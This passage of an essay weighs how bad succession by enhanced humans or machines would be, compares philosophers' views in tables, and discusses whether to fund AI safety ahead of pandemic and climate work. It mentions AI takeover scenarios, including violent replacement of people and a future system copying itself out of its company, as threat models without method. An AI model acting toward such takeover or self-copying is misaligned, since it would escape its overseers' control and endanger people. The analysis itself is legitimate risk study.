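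Agar also feared that post-persons might rightly sacrifice ordinary people outside emergencies. They might experiment on ordinary people to find cures for themselves, as scientists now experiment on monkeys, and ordinary people would make ideal subjects because they are so closely related to post-persons. Ordinary people would probably also be the last to receive the cures. Agar concluded that nobody should risk creating post-persons, because nobody owes it to them to bring them into existence, and if they never exist, they have no needs to meet.

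Speaking of Research, a group that defends experiments on animals, reached the opposite conclusion about its imaginary aliens, the Gorgons. It argued that a moral civilisation, however advanced, would recognise all moral agents as equals and would not experiment on humans. Jesse Gray argued in 2020 that radically enhanced beings would have a lower moral status than we do. Philosophers disagree about whether enhancement would raise, lower or leave unchanged a being's moral status, so they have not shown that ordinary people would lose their rights.

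Ordinary people could lose political control even if their lives were safe. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers a comparison with children. Adults do not let children vote, and they design institutions without considering what children can understand. Greatly enhanced people might claim the same right to run a political system too complicated for anyone else to take part in. This loss of control would not require a fourth level of moral status, since adults do not think children's lives matter less than their own.

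Agar's premise that post-persons would matter more than people could even support succession, since a planet full of them might be better than a planet full of us. Agar can resist this because he thinks nobody has a duty to create valuable beings, but that would not convince someone who wants the future to contain as much value as possible. On Buchanan's view, enhanced people might still have better lives than the people they replaced, but they would not have a higher moral status.

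### Three ways to lose the Earth

These arguments give different answers depending on how succession happens. The table compares three invented cases.

| | People gradually enhance their descendants | Conscious machines replace people peacefully | Machines without experience replace people by force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Parents choose, but their children and other families do not | People choose many of the steps, but few choose the result | None |
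| Killing | None | None | Billions of people |
| Continuity with human life | Family and culture | Culture | Little beyond records and tools |
| Consciousness | Almost certain | Assumed | None |
| Shared values | Likely, because parents raise the children | Possible | Unlikely |

In the first case, suppose each generation gained five IQ points. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, the average would be 100 points higher, yet no parents would have found their own children strange. *Weak transhumanism* similarly describes moderate enhancement as a path to radical enhancement. Cohen might regret the difference between the first generation and the last, but it is hard to name a generation that did anything wrong. Bostrom remarked that a hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman, and few people today think it was a catastrophe for our ancestors to have us as descendants.

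Consent is the main difficulty. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Bostrom quotes, feared that the living would gain power over defenceless later generations. Bostrom answered that more advanced descendants could undo any change they disliked. That answer depends on future technology, since nobody can now re-edit an adult's whole body. He argues more convincingly that no child has ever consented to its genes, and that good health and intelligence usually give a person more choices. Parents who dislike enhancement also need protection, because they might feel forced to use it so that their children could compete.

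The second case could happen through falling birth rates. If people came to prefer the company of machines and each couple had one child, every generation would be half the size of the one before. The population would fall from 8 billion to one person in about 33 generations, or some 800 years, without any killing. Moravec would consider this a success if the machines kept human culture alive. Williams, out of loyalty to humanity, would consider it a great loss, even though each couple had a right to its decision.

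We could not assume that machines that succeeded us were conscious. Moravec expected robots to develop a consciousness comparable with ours, but Platt noted that Moravec avoided the question of how to tell. Moravec said that a robot could act as if it were conscious and claim to be, but the claim would prove little, because a programmer could make an unconscious robot say the same thing.

A simple formula shows how much this doubt matters to someone who thinks a future without experience has no value:

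expected value of the successors' future = p × v

Here p is the probability that the machines are conscious, and v is the value of their future if they are, where humanity's own future has a value of 1. If p is 70%, v must be at least 1.43 for the exchange to be worthwhile, and if p is 10%, v must be at least 10. The formula leaves out loyalty to humanity and any wrong done during the takeover, so anyone who cares about those would require a higher v.

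The third case, which hardly anyone would defend, combines two separate evils, the killing of 8 billion people and a future in which eventually nobody is left to enjoy anything. Either could happen without the other. Conscious machines could kill everyone and still be able to enjoy the future, or machines without experience could inherit the Earth peacefully. Someone who counts deaths will think the violent takeover worse, but someone who cares mainly about the distant future will probably fear the peaceful one more.

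The third case could also be worse than a plague that killed every human. After a plague, other animals would survive, and another intelligent species might evolve. Machines that did not need clean air or farmland might destroy the other animals too.

### How severe is succession?

Most of these philosophers and scientists wrote about only one kind of successor, so many of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

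| Author | Enhanced descendants | Peaceful conscious machines | Violent machines without experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Gain, but less than from machines | Gain | Crushing, since no mind succeeds ours |
| Sutton | Acceptable | Gain | Unclear |
| Bostrom (2005) | Gain if people choose freely | Depends on the machines' inclinations | Crushing |
| Kass | Severe, even if everyone is healthy | Crushing | Crushing |
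| Sandel | Moderate | Not discussed | Crushing |
| Agar | Small if enhancement is moderate, severe if it creates post-persons | Severe if the machines outrank people | Crushing |
| Williams | Small while the descendants are still "us" | Crushing from a human point of view | Crushing |
| Buchanan | No loss of moral status | No loss of moral status | Crushing |

The authors disagree most about peaceful succession, but a reader who cannot decide between them can still estimate how bad it would be. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that replacement by peaceful machines would be harmless and a 20% chance that it would be as bad as extinction. She should then treat it as one-fifth as bad as extinction, so a 5% chance of it would matter as much as a 1% chance of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, 1% was the specialists' median forecast for extinction from an engineered pathogen. The method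 is rough, because people who disagree about morality may not share a scale for measuring loss, but it lets her give a disputed harm partial weight instead of ignoring it or counting it in full.

Even people who welcome successors have a reason to fear being replaced too soon. If intelligent life could last another billion years, waiting 200 years to learn whether machines are conscious would take only 0.00002% of that time, while replacing ourselves with machines that feel nothing would be a permanent mistake. Moravec could answer that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 5% chance of extinction each century, the chance of extinction during the wait would be nearly 10%. Waiting would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of making that mistake by more than ten percentage points.

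## Should these long-run dangers be put ahead of present ones?

A government deciding what to pay for needs to know how much good one more dollar or law would do. That depends partly on the size of the danger, but more spending on even an enormous danger may do little good if nobody knows how to reduce it or plenty of people are already trying. By that test, there is a good case for spending more on AI safety, but not for taking the money from work on pandemics and climate change. The case for spending more on precautions against enhanced people is much weaker.

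### Scale, neglect and tractability

Grant-makers in the effective altruism movement often judge a problem by its scale (how much good it would do to solve all of it), its neglect (how little others already spend) and its tractability (how much of it more work would solve). Roughly, these combine as follows:

good done by an extra dollar = scale × share solved if spending doubled ÷ current spending

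In an invented example, solving problem A would save a million lives a year. Governments already spend $100 billion on it, and doubling that would solve a tenth of the problem, so an extra million dollars saves one life. Solving problem B would save only 50,000 lives a year, and doubling the spending on it would solve just a hundredth of the problem. But the world spends only $10 million on B, so an extra million dollars saves 50 lives, even though B is smaller and harder to solve.

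A neglected problem gets a higher priority score because the first people to work on it can usually do the easiest and most useful work. But neglect can also be a sign that others looked and found nothing worth funding. Tractability is especially hard to judge for successors such as enhanced people or AI-run robots, because nobody can count the takeovers that were prevented in the way health workers can count the cases prevented by a vaccine programme.

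### What the world spends

Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research group that tracks climate spending, estimates that the world invested about $2.1 trillion in climate action in 2025. Most of this money is private. In 2024, when the total first passed $2 trillion, private investors supplied more than $1.2 trillion, and households spent $332 billion on things like electric cars and heat pumps. Growth has slowed from 30% in 2021 to an estimated 2–3% in 2025, and the group thinks the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035.

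Figures for pandemics are patchier. According to the OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities*, high-income countries spent $96 a head in 2022 on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics, while low-income countries spent $3.70. Multiplying the average for each income group by its population gives roughly $190 billion worldwide. That total includes services countries would want anyway, such as national laboratories and some immunisation programmes.

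*AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main charitable funders of AI safety work. Their grants total about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it through another. The list also leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety work, which may well cost more than all the grants together. Little of the money is likely to go to work on robots in particular, and no similar list seems to exist for genetically enhanced people.

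| | Yearly spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Climate action | About $2.1 trillion (2025) | Public and private investment |
| Pandemic preparedness | About $190 billion (2022) | Health spending, some of it routine |
| AI safety | About $550 million (2025) | Charitable grants only |

Climate action therefore receives nearly 4,000 times as much money as AI safety, but this ratio overstates how much more neglected AI safety is. A solar farm earns money for its owner, who would not otherwise have given the same sum to a research charity. Efforts against the different dangers compete for public money, donations and skilled people, and efforts against the older dangers are short of public money too. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) reports that total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record.

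Pandemic preparedness has the clearest case for more money. In the National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025), a panel advising the G20 group of large economies repeats its 2021 request for $15 billion a year in international funding. Governments have provided far less. The panel cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost over $700 billion a year on average, so the funding would pay for itself if it prevented about 2% of those losses.

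### Treaties and promises

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, though the United States has since left. The agreement obliges governments to submit climate plans and report on their progress, but they choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. They have also set financial goals, which IHLEG (2025), an expert group on climate finance, describes as at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, within a broader goal of $1.3 trillion.

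The WHO Pandemic Agreement is much less advanced. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025 but postponed an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. The agreement would then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

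The disagreement is mostly between rich and poor countries. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines made from it. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators plan three more rounds by March and hope to finish before the Assembly meets in May 2027.

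AI has no comparable global treaty. Most international arrangements are promises. In Seoul in 2024, for example, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below a limit, but each company set its own limit and nobody can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since August 2025 it has required makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it covers only systems sold or used in Europe. The law is stricter about enhanced people than about AI, even though enhanced people don't exist yet, because scores of countries already prohibit making a baby from an edited embryo.

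### Acting before the technology spreads

Governments can repeal an unnecessary rule, but people who lost control to a more capable successor might never regain it. Even someone who thinks displacement is unlikely can reasonably support some precautions to keep it avoidable, much as people insure their houses.

Rules are also easier to agree on before anyone depends on what they forbid. In 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there, and in 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had adopted them. But neither weapon was worth much money. Companies are already earning billions from AI, so it may be too late for an easy agreement.

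The pandemic talks suggest how long a harder negotiation could take. Countries decided to negotiate in December 2021, after COVID-19 had killed millions of people. If they finish in May 2027, the talks will have taken nearly five and a half years. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete kept doubling every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would grow about 600-fold in that time. The trend may not last, but a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before starting talks could easily be too late.

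This argument is much weaker for enhanced people. If doctors could edit many genes at once by 2055, the first edited children would become adults in the 2070s and would remain a small minority for decades afterwards. A parliament that waited until 2040 to see whether the method worked would lose very little. Monitoring clinics and banning unsafe experiments would be sensible, but there is no comparable need to hurry.

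### Present deaths and poor forecasts

Climate change already kills about 370,000 people a year through heat, and some ways to save lives now are cheap and well tested. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000.

Estimates for AI safety can look just as good, but nobody can check them. Suppose $10 billion removed a hundredth of the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100. If that risk is 3%, as specialists forecast in the 2022 tournament, the money would save 2.4 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation, at about $4,200 each. With the superforecasters' 0.4%, each life would cost about $31,000. If the money removed only a thousandth of the risk, both costs would be ten times as high. Trials show roughly how many deaths malaria nets prevent, but the hundredth is a guess about how much risk the money would remove.

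El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges two publications from that year which forecast that superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within about a decade. He points out that both forecasts depend on AI improving itself explosively, then becoming superintelligent, then having lethally wrong goals. If each step had a 50% chance given the one before, the chance of all three would be one in eight. This is a good objection to near-certainty, though people could also lose control of AI gradually, without explosive self-improvement. Specialists and superforecasters have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating recent progress in AI.

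Rules written early can also target the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is especially risky if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers have since found that they can make a model considerably more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, but the threshold does not count that computation. The treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted in 2002 to protect the human species would have banned editing embryos but not selecting them, a service that companies now sell.

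The engineer and philosopher David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what needs controlling. By the time its effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. Early measures are therefore safest when they gather information, as a duty to report accidents does, or when they are easy to revise. They are riskiest when they fix technical details for decades.

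### If every century is dangerous

Many arguments for putting extinction first depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges them with his model of a constant risk of extinction, r, in every century. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Lowering this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so the gain is:

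f × r × (1/r) = f centuries

Because r cancels out, removing a given fraction of the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth a whole century to someone who puts r at 1%, but only a twentieth of a century to someone who puts it at 20%.

The usual reply is that the present danger will pass, which is known as the time of perils hypothesis. The table shows how much this matters in Thorstad's model if risk drops from 20% to 0.1% a century.

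| When the risk drops | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 centuries |
| After 20 centuries | 1.9 centuries |
| After 5 centuries | 41 centuries |
| After this century | 100 centuries |

The drop in risk has to come soon and be large, and Thorstad sees good reason to doubt that it will. Settling other planets, for example, would protect humanity from an asteroid but perhaps not from machines that could follow people there.

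However, a later drop in risk can matter even if it is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that the danger ends with this century and a 90% chance that it never ends, halving this century's risk is worth about ten centuries on average, some 20 times the figure for constant risk. A critic of Thorstad makes a related point in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This is a good reply for anyone who finds a 10% chance reasonable, but if the chance is one in a thousand, as a sceptic might think, halving the risk is worth only 0.6 centuries. No evidence available now could settle which estimate is right.

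Thorstad's argument undermines only the claim that distant generations make every other cause trivial by comparison. It doesn't affect the case for protecting people who are already alive. If the risk of extinction were really 20%, halving it would save 800 million of them in expectation, which would be reason enough to act.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics say warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All of them then said how worried they were about various risks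 from AI.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a person can only worry about so much at once. But people who have just read a few headlines are very different from a regulator who has worked on one subject for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and official attention, all of which are limited. The experiments also compared AI's risks only with one another, so they did not test whether fear of AI draws attention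 away from pandemics or climate change.

Critics would have to show several things to establish that talk of extinction from AI has distracted institutions from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the claim that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, critics would still have to show that the money made present harms harder to address.

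Warnings of extinction may instead move too few people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs or damage to mental health. Several of them work for groups that campaign on AI, so they have practical experience of what persuades people but also an interest in the answer.

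### Shared precautions and forced choices

Some precautions are worth taking under almost any ranking of these dangers. Masks, ventilation and early detection of new diseases would help against a natural pandemic, a laboratory accident, or a virus designed with AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to build a designed virus, with or without AI. The panel advising the G20 wants rich and upper-middle-income countries to put 0.5% to 1% of their defence budgets into such work, according to the National Academy of Medicine. World military spending is about $2.7 trillion a year, mostly in those countries, so this could raise roughly $13 billion to $26 billion annually.

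Better security at AI companies would also make it harder for criminals to steal a model today and for a future system to copy itself elsewhere. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present social and political harms can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing misinformation might help people cooperate in a later crisis, even one that didn't involve AI. Cutting emissions has a similar indirect benefit, because a less disrupted world would be better able to manage new technology.

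Donors face a more direct choice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $34 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, around 86% went to AI and 7% to biological risks. Someone who thought engineered pandemics were the greater danger might reverse those shares, and no choice of projects could fully satisfy both views.

A long pause in AI development would give researchers more time to make AI systems safe, but it could also delay tools for fighting pandemics. The G20 panel expects AI to help design vaccines and detect outbreaks, as part of an international goal to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of a new threat. A pause limited to the largest general-purpose systems would keep most of the specialised medical tools but would forgo whatever the larger systems might have discovered. Banning heritable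 editing would similarly conflict with preventing inherited disease, but less severely, because parents can already avoid many single-gene diseases by testing embryos.
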